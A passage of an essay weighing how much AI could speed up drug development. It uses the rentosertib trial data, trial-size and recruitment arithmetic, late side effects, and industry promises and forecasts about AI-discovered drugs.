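The results so far are promising but uncertain. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, the amount of air they could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186). In the 17 on the placebo, it fell by an average of 20 millilitres (95% confidence interval −116 to 76).

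The gap between the two groups is therefore about 119 millilitres. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly calculated from the published intervals, is about −10 to 250 millilitres, so chance could still explain the gap. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

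Phase 3 should give a much clearer answer, because Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks. If half of them take the placebo and patients vary no more than they did in Phase 2a, the trial will measure the drug's effect to within about 40 millilitres. Patients will probably vary more over a year than over 12 weeks, so the margin of error may be wider. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a separate American trial, planned for 60 patients. That trial could show whether the drug also works outside China.

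### How trials could get shorter

Faster recruitment would shorten many trials. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial lasted 16 months, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Its 21 hospitals enrolled three or four patients each. If 71 hospitals had each enrolled one patient in the first month, the trial might have ended after about five months. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients. Some trials run until a set number of events, such as heart attacks, have occurred. Doubling the number of patients in these trials would roughly halve the wait.

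But if there were many more candidate drugs, there might not be enough patients to test them. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases of this lung disease per 100,000 Americans a year, or about 23,000 people. Even if all of them joined trials the size of rentosertib's Phase 3, there would be enough patients to test only about 70 drugs a year, and most patients never join a trial. 金融界 reports that experts at a Chinese forum in September 2026 said the growing number of AI-designed molecules was already putting more pressure on laboratories and clinical research.

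If AI chose targets well enough to raise the Phase 2 pass rate from 30% to 60%, the share of drugs that succeed would rise from 8% to 16%. With ten independent candidates for a disease, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 57% to 83%. (Candidates for the same target are not independent, because they all fail if the target is wrong.) But sceptics quoted by Axios think the failure rate could stay around 90%, because AI may not account for how differently people respond to a drug.

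More effective drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients required to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients.

Researchers could also save time by measuring something that changes early instead of waiting for the outcome patients care about. For HIV, the amount of virus in the blood predicted who would become ill, so trials could measure it over months instead of counting deaths over years. But early markers can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. A large trial later found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on the placebo. AI could suggest better markers from existing data, but researchers would still have to confirm each one against real outcomes,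 which may take years the first time.

Regulators could also shorten the process by approving more drugs after Phase 2 and requiring companies to keep studying them, as they already do for some serious diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for his particular mutation. Researchers had developed it in about six months, and the FDA let the doctors use it without the usual series of trials. The agency has since proposed a way to approve similar treatments on evidence from a few patients. Relying on so few patients makes sense when a disease is rare and deadly and its genetic cause is known, but it would be much riskier for a pill that millions of mostly healthy people might take for decades.

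### What more patients can't show

A bigger trial can reveal rare side effects, but it can't reveal late ones sooner. Researchers need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, and they could in principle recruit all of them at once. If a side effect appears only after five years, even a trial of a million patients won't reveal it in the first year.

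A drug's benefits can also take years to appear. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might have to be given to people in their fifties, many of whom wouldn't develop symptoms for 20 years even without it. Researchers could start with people at very high genetic risk, who fall ill sooner, or rely on changes in the brain as an early marker. A drug that slows ageing would be even harder to test directly.

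A superintelligence might eventually simulate the human body well enough to predict such effects. Regulators would want to compare its predictions with what happens to real patients before relying on them. They could use old trials for much of this, since the long-term results already exist, but a drug with a new mechanism might behave unlike any drug in those trials. Society could also decide to accept the risk of using a drug before anyone knows its long-term effects, which could easily be the right choice for a patient with two years to live.

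### Promises about AI and medicine

Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), which announced rentosertib's first full trial, called the company's work "several orders of magnitude faster and cheaper" than traditional drug discovery. It gives the usual time as three to six years, so Insilico's 18 months was two to four times faster. Even a speedup of two orders of magnitude would have meant finishing in 11 to 22 days. The cost figures look closer to the claim, at $2.6 million against $430 million, but the larger figure includes the cost of failed programmes.

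Other companies' early promises have gone worse. In 2020 the British company Exscientia announced a drug it had designed with AI in about a year instead of the usual four and a half, but its partner dropped the drug after Phase 1. The American company Recursion set out in the 2010s to find treatments for 100 diseases within a decade, but none of its drugs has won approval. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs as well as Google DeepMind, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year, but a year later he had moved the date to the end of 2026.

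These companies used much weaker AI than today's, so their failures don't show that AGI would fail too. But their AI mostly sped up the design stage, and designing a drug faster doesn't make it more likely to work.

The first drug that newspapers call AI-discovered may win approval soon. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib has finished its Phase 3 trials, and the FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether AI discovered it depends on how AI is defined. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to physics-based computer modelling that began around 2016, against a target researchers already knew was good.

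*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts and superforecasters what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. Under its strict definition, a drug counted only if it depended on AI abilities that did not exist before 2023. That excludes zasocitinib and probably rentosertib, whose target and molecule both date from before then.

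For 2040, the median expert forecast 25% and the median superforecaster 45%. A quarter of the experts expected less than 10%, and another quarter expected more than half. The 2040 forecast covers drugs approved in 2039, which have to enter trials by about 2032 if trials and review still take seven years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how companies design drugs over the next six years, and AI that arrives later could affect it only by shortening trials.

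A high share of drugs designed with AI wouldn't necessarily mean faster progress. If every company used AI to design its drugs but regulators approved no more drugs than before, the share would be 100% and patients would notice little difference. Forecasts of how many new drugs regulators will approve each year, or how many people will die of a given disease, would be more informative.

Murphy and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying in a 2025 television interview that AI might one day help people to "cure all disease". In the same interview, he suggested that this might happen within about a decade.

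Doctors recognise roughly 10,000 diseases, most of them rare and without an approved treatment. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. If 9,000 diseases each needed one new drug, the FDA would have to approve 900 a year to cover them all in ten years. At today's success rate, companies would have to start trials of about 11,000 drugs every year. One drug can sometimes treat several diseases, and regulators might approve a gene-editing method once and then let doctors adapt it to many mutations. But cancer alone will need many different drugs, and a treatment that helps patients is often not a cure.

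The *AI 2027* scenario places cures for many diseases in 2029, at most 20 months after superintelligence. A drug designed after superintelligence could complete a one-year trial in that time only if researchers recruited patients almost immediately and regulators required no earlier trials. The date is more plausible for drugs that were already in late-stage trials, or for diseases where recovery is obvious within weeks, such as many infections.
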